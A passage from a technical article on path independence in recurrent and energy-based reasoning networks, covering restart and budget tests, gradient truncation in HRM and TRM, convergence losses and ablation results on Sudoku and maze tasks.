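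A network is path independent on an input if it ends in the same long-run behaviour from every starting state. For example, the rule z ← (z + 1)/2 is path independent because every starting number converges to 1. The result of z ← z + 1 depends on the starting number and the number of steps, so that rule is not path independent. The long-run behaviour can also be a repeating cycle, provided every start leads to the same one.

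Anil and colleagues proposed that path-independent networks make better use of extra steps on problems harder than those in training. A path-independent process can still reach a wrong answer. Gradient descent on the shaped bowl, for example, is path independent, but every draft ends at 1.535y\* instead of y\*. A restart test therefore also needs a check that the answer is correct after a long run.

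### Restarting from another problem's end state

To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues defined the Asymptotic Alignment score. For two inputs, A and B, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the network on each input from a state of all zeros, and save the two end states.
2. Run A again from B's end state, and B again from A's end state.
3. For each input, compute the cosine similarity of its two end states, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.
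4. Average the results.

Two states that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The states (3, 4) and (4, 3), which are about 16 degrees apart, score 0.96. In practice, the calculation uses a larger batch of inputs.

The swap is a demanding restart because the new starting state encodes the answer to a different problem, and it needs only two runs per input. Comparing directions makes the score independent of the hidden state's scale, which varies between training runs. But the score also ignores differences in length, so any two positive drafts in the one-number bowl would score 1. Anil and colleagues reached the same conclusions with three other similarity measures, but those also compared only directions.

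The experiments focused on two tasks with adjustable difficulty. In the prefix-sum task, the input is a string of bits, and the network must output 1 at each position where the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 everywhere else, so 1011 should give 1101. Training used strings of 32 bits. In the maze task, the input is a picture of a maze and the output is the shortest route through it. Training used mazes of 9 × 9 cells.

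Among networks trained with different settings, those with higher alignment scores tended to be more accurate on long runs. Path-independent networks kept improving with more steps, while path-dependent networks got worse once they ran for more steps than they had in training.

### Searching for the worst starting state

Tests with swapped end states may miss the most harmful starting states, so Anil and colleagues also searched for harmful ones directly. They used an optimization algorithm to adjust the starting state so that the end state pointed as far as possible from its usual direction. They allowed any starting state and didn't use the correct answer in the search. They ran the tests on 13 × 13 mazes and 64-bit strings, both larger than those used in training.

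| Network | Alignment score | Accuracy | Alignment after attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Prefix sums, path dependent | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Prefix sums, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The first maze network solved 87% of mazes from its usual start and none from the adversarial starts, so its accuracy from the usual start was a poor guide to its accuracy from other starts. The attack didn't measurably change the path-independent networks' results.

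The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the path-dependent maze network ran for 12 steps in the test and the path-independent one ran for up to 500, which gives the effect of a bad start more time to fade. But a longer run would not have helped the path-dependent network, because its ordinary accuracy was highest at 12 steps among budgets of up to 60 steps.

Both maze networks were trained end-to-end, one through 8 steps and the other through 32, which may explain part of the difference between them. In the two-parameter bowl with steepness 1, end-to-end training through 8 steps puts the minimum at 1.76y\*, and through 32 steps at 1.04y\*. Training through more steps leaves less room to fit the minimum to the step count.

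### Changing path independence on purpose

A third factor could explain the correlation between alignment and accuracy, so Anil and colleagues retrained 12 prefix-sum networks with one change at a time. In one version, half of each training batch started from random noise and the other half from zeros, the start used at test time. In another, the number of steps varied randomly during training. Both changes raised the alignment score and improved accuracy, including on longer strings. A third version added a penalty for reaching similar end states from different starts, which lowered both the score and the accuracy.

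These results from real networks support what the bowl suggested about random starts and random step counts. They also show that a network can perform poorly after the number of steps used in training and still have learned the right rule. Some networks trained through only five steps with mixed starts were inaccurate and far from settling after five steps but, like the local energy in the bowl, gave the right answer when run for much longer.

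A network also doesn't have to settle during training to become path independent. Anil and colleagues trained one equilibrium model for mazes with the standard gradient for fixed points and another with an approximation that takes less compute. On mazes of the training size, the second model had a residual of 11.83, compared with 1.4 for the first, but its alignment score was 0.96 and its accuracy was 99.96%. On 25 × 25 mazes, it was still 99.88% accurate.

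### Two solvers with the same accuracy

Anil and colleagues trained a maze network by repeating f and passing gradients through every step, then ran it with two solvers. One repeated f as in training. The other, Broyden's method, uses earlier steps to estimate how the residual changes, then moves toward the point where the residual should be zero. Accuracy was 99.98% with repetition and 99.97% with Broyden's method.

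The residuals, however, showed that the two solvers had settled into different cycles. The hidden states didn't follow the same pattern.

This is possible because, as with the neural ODE classifiers, a shift that leaves the decoded answer unchanged does not affect accuracy. The final layer keeps only the highest-scoring label for each pixel, so two solvers can cycle through different hidden states that all decode to the same route. Equal accuracy shows that both runs ended in states that decode correctly, but not that they ended in the same state or reached it in the same way.

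As with neural ODEs, a disagreement between solvers is not necessarily evidence of steering. For example, Broyden's method can find the fixed point of z ← 3 − 2z, which is 1, but repeating the update moves z away from it. A reasonable standard for passing a solver swap is that both solvers give the right answer on long runs and each gives consistent results after restarts. The maze network meets this standard, with an alignment score of 0.99 under both solvers.

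### How far back the gradient goes in HRM and TRM

Interest in these tests revived in 2025, when small recurrent networks began to solve puzzles that much larger language models could not. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced the first of these networks to attract wide attention, HRM, which has 27 million parameters and two hidden states. A low-level network updates one state at every step, while a high-level network updates the other only at the end of each cycle.

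In its usual setting, HRM makes two low-level updates and one high-level update, then repeats all three. These six evaluations form a segment, and a full run has 16 segments. Training compares the decoded answer with the correct one at the end of each segment, then applies a stop-gradient. Training is therefore local between segments, and every segment has the finished answer as its target.

Inside a segment, HRM passes gradients only through the last two of the six evaluations. This is the one-step gradient, so called because it covers one step of each network. Its justification comes from the theory of fixed points. Suppose that z is a single number that has settled at z\*, and that θ is one of the network's parameters. A change in θ moves z\* directly, and the moved z\* then feeds back into f. The total effect is

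dz\*/dθ = (direct effect of θ on f) / (1 − j)

where j is the slope of f with respect to z. The one-step gradient keeps the direct effect and leaves out the division. If j = 0.5, the result is half as large as it should be but has the right sign.

The formula applies only at a fixed point. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) objects that HRM uses it after just four evaluations, with no guarantee that the states have settled. Even in the HRM paper's example of a longer run, the residuals stayed above zero.

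Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) doesn't need that assumption. A single two-layer network revises a working state six times and then updates the answer once. These seven evaluations form one recursion, and each segment contains three recursions. The first two run without gradients, and training backpropagates through all seven evaluations of the third. TRM still stops gradients between segments.

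TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles with 1,000 for training and about 423,000 for testing. *Energy-Based Reasoners* has since reported a higher score. Each row between TRM and HRM in the table shows the result of undoing one of TRM's design choices.

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| HRM's method of learning when to stop | 86.1% |
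| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
| No running average of the weights | 79.9% |
| Four layers and three working-state updates | 79.5% |
| Self-attention instead of a simpler layer | 74.7% |
| Two recursions with two working-state updates each | 73.7% |
| One-step gradient | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

Changing the gradient made the largest difference, at 31 points. With the one-step gradient, TRM was barely better than HRM despite all its other changes. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried passing gradients through the last four evaluations, which didn't help, and replacing the recursion with a true fixed-point solver, which slowed training and worsened the results.

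However, backpropagating through more evaluations isn't always better. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) compared backpropagating through all 21 evaluations of a segment with using only the last seven, as TRM does. They tested a network with one hidden state and another with two.

| Gradient passes through | One hidden state | Two hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 evaluations | 74.7% | 69.8% |
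| Last 7 evaluations | 67.2% | 75.4% |

Truncating the gradient lowered the first network's score by 7.5 points and raised the second's by 5.6. For networks with two states, the two studies suggest that seven evaluations work better than two or 21, although the studies used different training settings. Huang and colleagues conclude that the effect of having two states is hard to separate from the rest of the training method.

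The timing of the weight updates mattered more. A single-state network solved 47.1% of the puzzles when training updated its weights once after the whole run, and 74.7% when training updated them after every segment. Both versions used a stop-gradient between segments. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to each new segment starting from a state that the current network can reach.

These figures show how much a gradient through earlier steps can improve accuracy, but not whether it makes the network more dependent on its starting state or step count.

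### HRM settles on wrong answers

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) examines what HRM does once it has an answer. When HRM solved a Sudoku-Extreme test puzzle, it kept the solution through the remaining segments. But on much easier puzzles, with only a row or a single cell blank, it stayed stable only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it found the solution within two segments and then replaced it with a wrong grid. More rarely, it never solved a puzzle with one empty cell.

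Ren and Liu attribute the instability to the combination of the one-step gradient and the training data. Each segment learns to solve extremely hard puzzles in one go, so the network has little training in leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged until late in the process. To fix this, they added an easier copy of every training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. The instability disappeared, and accuracy on the hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

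The remedy changed the puzzles but kept the one-step gradient, so it supports the explanation's claim about data better than its claim about gradients. The test is also less direct than starting the network at the right answer to a familiar puzzle, because a nearly complete grid is an unfamiliar input.

Ren and Liu found that the error on a single hard puzzle usually drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. In some of the failures, the hidden state had settled at a fixed point that decoded to a wrong grid. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from segment to segment, which looks like steady refinement.

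Ren and Liu then restarted HRM from different states on a puzzle it had eventually solved. It reached the solution in one or two segments when it started closer to the correct fixed point. When it started closer to a wrong one, it stayed nearby for a long and variable time, and in some runs it never left. Moving from the wrong fixed point toward the solution first slightly increased the number of repeated digits and then reduced it to zero, so the wrong point was roughly a local minimum in the number of broken Sudoku rules. Ren and Liu caution that this doesn't prove HRM is minimizing such a count.

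HRM can settle properly on a wrong answer, so a small residual shows only that it has settled. This is almost the reverse of the fault in the shaped bowl, where the answer was right after ten steps but the resting point was wrong.

Because the outcome depends so much on the path, giving HRM several attempts helps. Ren and Liu renumbered the digits of each puzzle in nine ways, ran HRM on every version, and took a majority vote among the runs that halted. This raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting among ten copies of the network saved at different points in training gave 64.2%. Combining both methods with the easier training puzzles raised accuracy to 96.9%. Renumbering changes the input, so it isn't a pure restart test, but it preserves the puzzle's logic, and a network that had learned only that logic would gain nothing from it.

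### Training for longer runs and more restarts

Huang and colleagues tried to remove this dependence during training. A TRM-style network always starts from the same hidden state, so they trained one from random states instead, then added a little noise to every step. They measured the effect by running 128 restarts and computing a path-independence gap, for which lower is better.

| Training | Gap, Sudoku | Gap, mazes | Accuracy, Sudoku | Accuracy, mazes |
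|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start | 3.58% | 28.60% | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Random starts | 0.10% | 3.73% | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| Random starts and noise | 0.13% | 1.33% | 86.4% | 82.2% |

The gain was small on Sudoku and large on mazes, where the original network had depended much more on its starting state. On Sudoku, the average over five training runs of each kind rose from 84.3% to 86.2%, a difference well outside the variation between runs.

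The resulting network, the Equilibrium Reasoner, also passes a budget test that extends far beyond the maximum of 16 segments used in training. On a sample of 2,048 Sudoku puzzles, a single run solved 84.3% after 16 segments, 90.9% after 64, 94.6% after 256 and 96.1% after 1,024. Accuracy kept rising up to 64 times the training maximum, so the network had learned more than how to be right at the sixteenth segment.

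The network isn't fully path independent. On the full Sudoku test set, one run of 64 segments solved 93.0% of the puzzles, while combining 128 such runs solved 99.8%. Combining runs would change nothing if every run gave the same answer to a given puzzle, so on several percent of the puzzles, the random start or the added noise still determines whether the network finds the solution.

One way to combine the runs is to choose the one with the smallest residual. This generally matched or beat a majority vote for the Equilibrium Reasoner, but it could do worse for the original TRM because some of the runs with the smallest residuals had settled on wrong answers. Huang and colleagues therefore treat convergence as a learned signal that is useful only if training has tied it to correctness.

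Huang and colleagues also found a cause of failed budget tests that is unrelated to steering. In the maze set used for HRM and TRM, most mazes have several shortest routes, but only one is labeled correct. Recurrent networks trained on this set didn't improve reliably on longer runs. The researchers attribute this to the labels and built a new set, used in the table above, in which every maze has a single shortest route.

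### Right answers from states that keep moving

If a network settles when it has finished, its residual can serve as a stopping criterion. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which repeats one update until the relative residual falls below 0.1, so harder puzzles get more steps. With 7 million parameters, FPRM solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme.

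On some inputs the state circled a fixed point without reaching it. Movahedi and colleagues dealt with this by damping the update:

z ← η·f(z, x) + (1 − η)·z

For example, the rule z ← 2.2 − 1.2z has a fixed point at 1, but each step multiplies the distance from 1 by −1.2, so the state alternates between sides of 1 and moves farther away. Damping with η = 0.5 changes the factor to −0.1, and the state converges quickly. Damping doesn't move the fixed point, whereas a smaller step in a plug-and-play method can change the image it converges to. FPRM reduces η automatically when the residual stops improving.

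FPRM did well on the budget test. When Movahedi and colleagues ran it far beyond its training depth, accuracy rose and then levelled off. During training, a stop-gradient after each limited window of steps had kept gradients from passing back into earlier windows.

But FPRM usually isn't at a fixed point when it stops. In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) ran the published network on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 89% of them. None of the final states had a relative residual below 0.001, and the median was 0.031. On one puzzle they followed in detail, FPRM stopped at step 36 with the right answer. Its residual was near 0.01 and stayed there when they kept the network running. The damping at that point was too weak to shrink the oscillation, because η was about 0.99 and needed to be below 0.966.

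Daulbaev and colleagues also let FPRM run for 8,000 steps on 128 puzzles. In 75% of the puzzles, applying the undamped update once more still enlarged some small disturbances to the state. They describe this as a diagnostic, not proof that the state is unstable. Damping can make an update converge even when the undamped version would not.

The movement may even be useful. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reports that the hidden states of FPRM and HRM alternate or spiral near a solution, and that suppressing the alternation in FPRM before its answer had stabilized worsened its performance. The decoded answer can be steady while the state is still changing, as with Anil and colleagues' two solvers, so a nonzero residual is weak evidence of a fault.

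Daulbaev and colleagues' own design makes the residual easier to interpret by removing the separate layer that decodes the hidden state. In a Sudoku, the draft gives each cell a probability for every digit, plus a few extra values for working memory. Each step outputs a new set of probabilities, and the most likely digits are the current answer. The residual then directly measures how much the prediction is still changing. For this kind of update, a theorem guarantees that at least one fixed point exists, but not that it is correct or that the network will reach it.

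Changes to training addressed those two problems. A quarter of the runs start from random probabilities, and on Sudoku the maximum number of steps varies widely from batch to batch. Varying this limit discourages the network from overshooting the solution, as it does in the bowl. An extra term in the Sudoku loss penalizes the residual near the end of each run. The network solved 95.1% of Sudoku-Extreme with up to 35,000 steps per puzzle, after training on runs that averaged about 32 steps. A few puzzles still settled on a stable but incorrect grid.

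## Energy-Based Transformers and Energy-Based Reasoners

HRM, TRM and the other recurrent reasoners learn their whole update, which leaves no energy to inspect. Two recent designs, Energy-Based Transformers and Energy-Based Reasoners, instead reach an answer by gradient descent on a learned energy. Both train the network through at least some of those steps, much as in the x·sin(x) experiment, where the learned energy's minima were misplaced. But both also vary the descent during training so that the network can't rely on one particular run, and published ablations for both remove these measures one at a time.

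### Predicting a token in two or three steps

A language model normally predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a single pass. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) replaces that pass with a search. Its network takes the text so far and a draft prediction, and outputs a single number for the pair, called the energy. The draft has a number for each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary and starts as random noise. Gradient descent then improves the draft by lowering the energy, and the final draft gives each token a probability.

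The stated rule is to minimize the energy until it converges. In training, though, the networks mostly took only two or three steps, because taking more made training unstable.

With two steps, a one-number draft and the loss ½(y(2) − y\*)², the end-to-end gradient is short enough to write out. For a network parameter θ, it is

−γ·(y(2) − y\*)·[ds(1)/dθ + (1 − γc)·ds(0)/dθ]

Here s(0) and s(1) are the slopes at the first two drafts, c is the curvature of the energy at y(1), and each derivative holds the draft fixed. The second term in the brackets adjusts the first slope for its effect on the final draft. A stop-gradient between the two steps removes exactly this term.

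Both ds/dθ and c are second derivatives of the energy. For a draft of 50,277 numbers, c is a table with about 2.5 billion entries. Training never builds the table, because it needs only the table's product with a single vector, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Gladstone and colleagues estimate that training with one descent step takes 3.33 times as much computation as training an ordinary transformer of the same size, and that two steps take 6.66 times as much.

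### Replayed drafts, noise and varied steps

Runs of two or three steps cover little of the energy landscape, so Gladstone and colleagues added three techniques. A replay buffer saves finished drafts, and some later runs start from them, which imitates a longer descent. Random noise at every step, as in Langevin sampling, spreads the drafts over more of the landscape. Randomizing the step size and the number of steps varies the path. Amos and Yarats had suggested randomizing the number of steps to force the output to a local minimum.

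The ablation tested each network on strings of brackets that it had to close in the right order, which were unlike the training data. The score was perplexity, which is lower when the network gives the correct token a higher probability. The table shows how much perplexity improved when each network took extra steps, and when it also ran from several noisy starts and kept the draft with the lowest energy.

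| Training setup | Extra steps | Extra steps and lowest-energy draft |
|---|---|---|
| All aids | +7.19% | +18.7% |
| No random step size | −1.47% | +0.19% |
| No random number of steps | 0.00% | +9.65% |
| No noise | +17.2% | +17.0% |
| No replay buffer | +14.8% | +17.8% |

Varying the path during training made longer runs useful. With a fixed step size, extra steps made the predictions slightly worse, as expected if the energy landscape was fitted to its training budget. With a fixed number of training steps per prediction, extra steps made no difference.

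The other two aids, noise and the replay buffer, reduced the benefit of a longer run. Removing either one more than doubled that benefit, even though the buffer was meant to imitate longer runs. Gladstone and colleagues explain the noise result as a trade-off. Without noise, training mostly covers paths that lead straight to the minimum, which helps a single run but leaves other regions poorly defined.

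Each percentage compares a network with itself, so the table doesn't show which network predicted the brackets best. A network with poor first drafts has more room to improve. All the experiments also used the same random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The last column also serves as a rough restart test, as combining runs did for the Equilibrium Reasoner. In the full setup, choosing among runs by energy raised the improvement from 7.19% to 18.7%, so the outcome still depended on the starting point or the noise. Without noise, choosing gained nothing, either because the runs gave the same result or because their energies didn't show which was better.

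Even the gain from extra steps in the full setup is weaker evidence against steering than it looks, because the text was unfamiliar and the draft may simply not have passed the answer yet. If the shaped bowl, with its minimum at 1.535y\*, is only half as steep on an unfamiliar input, ten steps reach 0.62y\* and twenty reach 0.98y\*. The extra ten steps nearly remove the error, although the minimum is as misplaced as before, and by forty steps the draft has overshot to 1.34y\*.

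Gladstone and colleagues also noticed that networks trained with smaller step sizes developed steeper slopes. Halving the step size and doubling the whole energy leaves every draft unchanged and every minimum in the same place, so the steeper slopes show only that the network adapts its scale to the optimizer. They are not evidence that it misplaces its minima, despite the resemblance to the image generators whose slopes shrank as their chains grew longer.

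### A variant with a stop-gradient between steps

The appendix describes a second variant that comes close to local training. It detaches the draft between steps with a stop-gradient and computes the loss after every step. In the two-step example, its gradient is

−γ·[(y(1) − y\*)·ds(0)/dθ + (y(2) − y\*)·ds(1)/dθ]

The first slope is now trained to reduce only the first step's error. Gladstone and colleagues call this detached variant System 1, after psychologists' term for fast thinking, and the connected variant System 2. They recommend System 1 because it is easier and more stable to train, and they used it for many of their experiments on how performance grows with data and model size. They used System 2 to test longer runs on text. They connect the steps to give the network more time before its prediction must be accurate, and this freedom also makes steering possible.

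They compared the two variants only on pretraining. The connected variant had a higher loss at the scales they tested, but its loss fell at the same rate or slightly faster as they scaled up training. They concluded that scaling results from the detached variant should generally carry over to the connected one.

This comparison doesn't isolate the stop-gradient. The detached variant had none of the three aids, learned its own step size, and computed its loss at every step. It also benefited from a learned label for the step number, which gives each step a slightly different landscape. A run with more steps than in training would therefore need untrained labels. The comparison doesn't test the two variants against each other on longer runs or restarts, so it can't show whether detaching the drafts put the minima in better places.

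Gladstone and colleagues found that, without the System 2 settings, image denoising improved with extra computation. On images noisier than those in training, their network reached 23.29 dB, against 19.56 dB for a diffusion transformer. The extra computation consisted of feeding the cleaned image back in as a new noisy input. Each pass had a different landscape, so the result doesn't show where a longer descent on the first landscape would have ended under the detached settings.

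### Training a reasoner in segments

*Energy-Based Reasoners*, which shares three authors with the transformer paper, applies energy descent to puzzles. The energy scores a hidden state instead of the answer. On Sudoku, the state has a vector of 256 numbers for each cell, and a final layer decodes these vectors into digits. Each step adds noise to the state, moves it in the direction that lowers the energy, and rescales each cell's vector to a fixed length, which keeps the state on a sphere.

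Training divides a run into segments, as TRM does, and each segment works as follows:

1. Draw a step size between 200 and 250 and a number of steps between 15 and 21, or between 7 and 15 in the first segment.
2. Run all but the last seven steps without keeping the information needed for backpropagation.
3. Run the last seven steps and compare the decoded answer with the correct one after each, giving later steps more weight.
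4. Pass the gradient back through those seven steps and update the network.
5. Detach the end state and use it to start the next segment, unless the state has nearly stopped moving.

On Sudoku, training allows up to four segments, or at most 78 steps.

Limiting the gradient to seven steps would not prevent shaping by itself, as the two-parameter bowl showed. Segments add a stronger constraint, much as a random number of steps does, because the same landscape has to lead to the right answer at the end of every segment. The constraint is looser in practice because training usually drops a state early once it has nearly stopped moving, though it delays this in a tenth of cases.

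Random step sizes add pressure in the same direction, but the amount depends on their range. Suppose half of the bowl's training runs use a step size of 0.08 and half use 0.1, the same ratio as 200 to 250. With steepness 1 and ten steps, no single minimum gives the right answer at both sizes. The best compromise places the minimum at 1.64y\*, which gives outputs of 0.92y\* and 1.07y\*, an error of about 7%. Training can reduce this error by making the bowl steeper. At steepness 3, the best minimum is at 1.05y\* and the error is about 2%. Narrow randomization therefore penalizes shaping only mildly. If the step sizes were 0.05 and 0.2, the error at steepness 1 would be 36%.

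*Energy-Based Reasoners* reports what happened to accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme when one part of the design changed:

| Training | Puzzles solved in one run |
|---|---|
| Full method | 98.96% |
| Fixed step size | 97.59% |
| Learned halting head instead of the convergence loss | 92.42% |
| Learned update instead of energy descent | 60.05% |
| No convergence loss | 45.32% |

Fixing the step size lowered accuracy by only 1.37 percentage points. The drop is probably real, since the best version of the reasoner varied by about 0.1 points between training seeds, although each ablation used one seed. The fixed-step network still had random starts, noise, a random number of steps and the convergence loss, any of which could have limited shaping. Its accuracy also doesn't show how it would perform with other step sizes, which is where a network fitted to one step size would fail.

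### Training right answers to stay still

Removing the convergence loss did far more damage. This loss is also the part of the design that most complicates a stationarity check. It starts from the residual r, the average relative change in the state over the last two steps of a segment. A formula turns the residual into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp((r − 0.25)/0.05))

The loss is −ln(p) if the decoded answer is right and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. On Sudoku, a residual of 0.10 gives p = 0.95, so the loss is 0.05 for a right answer and 3.05 for a wrong one. At a residual of 0.40, the loss is 3.05 for a right answer and 0.05 for a wrong one. Training therefore favors small residuals, meaning little further movement, when the answer is right and large residuals when it is wrong.

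The large drop in accuracy without this loss doesn't cleanly measure shaping. *Energy-Based Reasoners* attributes the drop to overfitting when no other part of the network learns when to halt. With a learned halting head in place of the loss, accuracy recovered to 92.42%, so the loss's advantage over ordinary halting was 6.5 points. The ablation also doesn't show accuracy at different run lengths, which would help distinguish a network fitted to its budget, which solves most puzzles after four segments and then drifts away from the solutions, from one with some other fault that makes it equally poor at every length.

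After this training, correct predictions on test puzzles approached points where the gradient vanishes, while wrong ones kept larger gradients and continued to change. This mainly shows that the network learned the behavior the convergence loss rewards and that this behavior generalized to new puzzles. It can't show that gradient descent training would have put right answers at minima without the extra loss. The same result would be strong evidence against shaping in a network trained only on the error of its final draft.

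Although the convergence loss is a reason to discount the stationarity check, it may also have corrected misplaced minima in the energy landscape. The slope at a point doesn't depend on the optimizer that reached it, so if the slope is zero at a right answer, gradient descent with any step size will leave the answer in place, apart from the noise, and so will Newton's method.

How well the remedy works depends on how still the state has to be. A residual of 0.10 satisfies the loss almost completely, but a state that kept moving in one direction at that rate would travel a quarter of the way around the sphere in about 16 steps. A small residual over two steps could therefore mean either that the state has settled or that it is drifting slowly.

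A landscape that is flat around the right answer could also pass the test, because its slope there is zero even though it doesn't attract the state. On Sudoku, the noise rules this out early in the run. It starts at 0.4 times the size of the state, which on a flat landscape would move the state by about 0.38 of its length at every step. That is well above the threshold of 0.25, so the slopes have to push the state back to keep the residual low. Later in the run the noise falls to 0.05, and a flat landscape would pass. On the maze task, the noise stays at 0.4 but the threshold is 0.75, so a flat landscape would pass throughout.

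### Sixteen times as many segments

*Energy-Based Reasoners* includes a long run, which can distinguish a resting point from a slow drift. The network was trained with at most four segments and tested with up to 64 on the full test set. These results are for the best version of the reasoner, which also follows two states for each training puzzle and learns from the better one.

| Segments | Solved in one run | Solved by the lowest-energy run of five |
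|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.04% | 99.15% |
| 16 | 96.83% | 99.69% |
| 32 | 98.74% | 99.84% |
| 64 | 99.41% | 99.90% |

The longest runs had 1,344 steps, about 17 times the training maximum, and accuracy was still rising. A network overfit to the number of steps used in training would have lost correct answers over such a run.

A comparison with early stopping suggests that the solved puzzles also stayed solved. When each run stopped as soon as its gradient norm fell below 0.2, runs averaged 5.6 segments and accuracy was 99.41%. Accuracy was the same after 64 segments without early stopping. Most puzzles therefore ran for more than a thousand extra steps with no net loss of right answers. Gains and losses could have cancelled, but only if they matched closely. This is better evidence of stationarity than a small gradient, because training never applied the convergence loss to runs this long.

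The last column shows how much the results still depended on the random start and the noise. Choosing among five runs solved 7.1% more of the puzzles than a single run after eight segments, and 0.5% more after 64. Because a Sudoku has one solution, runs that solve it must agree on the answer. The results therefore approach path independence as the runs lengthen.

The evidence is thinner on the other tasks. The maze test used 16 segments after training with six. The tests on two puzzles with several solutions, placing queens on a chessboard and coloring graphs, used the same number of segments as training. Training on these two puzzles also started some runs from states that contained part or all of the solution, so starting from the right answer would be a poor test, as it was in the x·sin(x) experiment that trained from the right answer. On Sudoku, every training run started from pure noise,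 so the same test would be informative.

### Reading the energy along the way

The energy and the gradient norm are both available at every step, which makes these networks easier to probe than ones that learn the whole update. In the reasoner, solved puzzles ended at lower energies than unsolved ones. This difference is more informative than the difference in gradient norm, because the loss depends on the decoded answers and on how far the state moves, but not on the energy's value.

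Choosing the lowest-energy state from several runs picked the right answer more often than choosing the state with the smallest gradient or residual. It did nearly as well as a perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever any run has found one. Some runs had settled in spurious minima, where a small gradient doesn't indicate a correct answer but the energy still helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

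This ranking required a change to the energy function, however. On the mazes, the first version added up a contribution from every cell, and the network learned negative contributions for cells on the path. A longer path could then have a lower energy than a shorter one, although the task was to find the shortest route. Minimizing the energy could therefore lead away from the right answer, much as descent does in the shaped bowl. Forcing every contribution to be positive fixed this.

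Gladstone and colleagues found a similar fault in their language models. In networks trained on less text, choosing the lowest-energy prediction from ten sometimes gave worse results than choosing from two. They suspect that a larger set was more likely to contain a bad prediction with a very low energy. The problem shrank as training continued. They also found that, over successive steps, the energy fell quickly to a low value for easy tokens such as "the" and "but", while for harder ones such as "fox" it stayed high and did not settle. The energy reflected how predictable a token was, but that doesn't establish that the minimum for an easy token was in the right place.

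*NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) shows that these readings depend on how the steps interact. It gives each token of a text its own energy and moves all the tokens at once. Training runs a fixed number of steps and requires only that the end point match the data, not that it be an energy minimum. The model can also learn a matrix that rescales and mixes the components of each step. Without constraints on that matrix, the update is not guaranteed to lower the energy.

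Dehmamy and colleagues ran a network for 30 steps on nested arithmetic, with the matrix fixed so that the update had to lower the energy eventually. Every run ended at a lower energy than it started, but the energies of individual tokens rose and fell along the way because each depends on earlier tokens that are still changing. They therefore consider energy changes and gradient norms unreliable as stopping signals when all the tokens are updated together. The Energy-Based Transformer keeps the known text fixed and lowers the energy of each prediction separately, so a change in energy is easier to interpret.

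### Optimizers that neither paper tried

Dai and Du describe two ways to use more computation on a learned energy: taking more steps from one start, or comparing the energies of several starts. The two papers test both but keep the optimizer nearly the same as in training. *Energy-Based Reasoners* trains with step sizes from 200 to 250 and up to 21 steps per segment, and tests at the top of both ranges. Gladstone and colleagues mention other samplers, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the draft momentum, but only as future work.

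Neither paper reports running a trained network with momentum, Newton's method, a different sampler or a step size outside the training range. Neither reports using much smaller steps, with enough of them to cover the same distance. Training with random step sizes from 200 to 250 makes a landscape work for a narrow family of gradient descents, all with the same kind of noise. For the reasoner on Sudoku, the long runs are good evidence that right answers are stable points for that family. Whether another optimizer starting from noise would find the same answers is untested.

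## Networks trained one refinement step at a time

Energy-Based Transformers and Energy-Based Reasoners both learn from drafts that the optimizer has already moved. Denoising, a form of local training, can be done without the optimizer. It adds random noise to a right answer and trains the network to predict the direction back to that answer. Most current image generators learn this way. Like plug-and-play denoisers, they therefore show what swapping the optimizer does when steering is not the explanation.

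### A loss with only one draft in it

A typical denoising update has four steps:

1. Take a right answer y\* and draw noise ε from a standard normal distribution.
2. Mix them into a corrupted draft, ỹ = s·y\* + σ·ε, where σ sets the noise level and s = √(1 − σ²).
3. Compute the slope of the energy at ỹ.
4. Adjust the network to reduce (slope − ε)².

Gradient descent subtracts the slope, so after this training it moves the draft against the noise and toward the answer.

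The corrupted draft ỹ depends only on the data and a random number generator, so changing a network parameter changes the slope at ỹ but not ỹ itself. Unlike the end-to-end loss, the denoising loss doesn't involve later drafts, the step size or the number of steps, so training can't reduce it by making one step compensate for another.

In the two-parameter bowl, this loss determines both a and m. With σ = 0.6 and s = 0.8, the slope a(ỹ − m) equals ε for every draft only if a = 1.67 and m = 0.8y\*. Dividing by s then puts the minimum at y\*. Starting from zero, ten steps of size 0.1 would reach only 0.84y\*, and twenty would reach 0.97y\*.

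If there are two right answers, at −1 and 1, the best slope for denoising a noisy draft points to an average of the two. When σ is above 0.71, the landscape has a single minimum at 0, which is neither answer. Denoising also doesn't ensure that a run of steps stays among drafts like those the network trained on. A network trained one step at a time can therefore fail over a long run without having learned to steer.

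### The same puzzles with and without the optimizer

The nearest thing to a comparison on reasoning tasks comes from two related systems, IREM and IRED. Du, Li and colleagues trained IREM with a loss on the result of five descent steps (*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, 2022). Du, Mao and Tenenbaum replaced that loss with denoising in IRED (*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, 2024).

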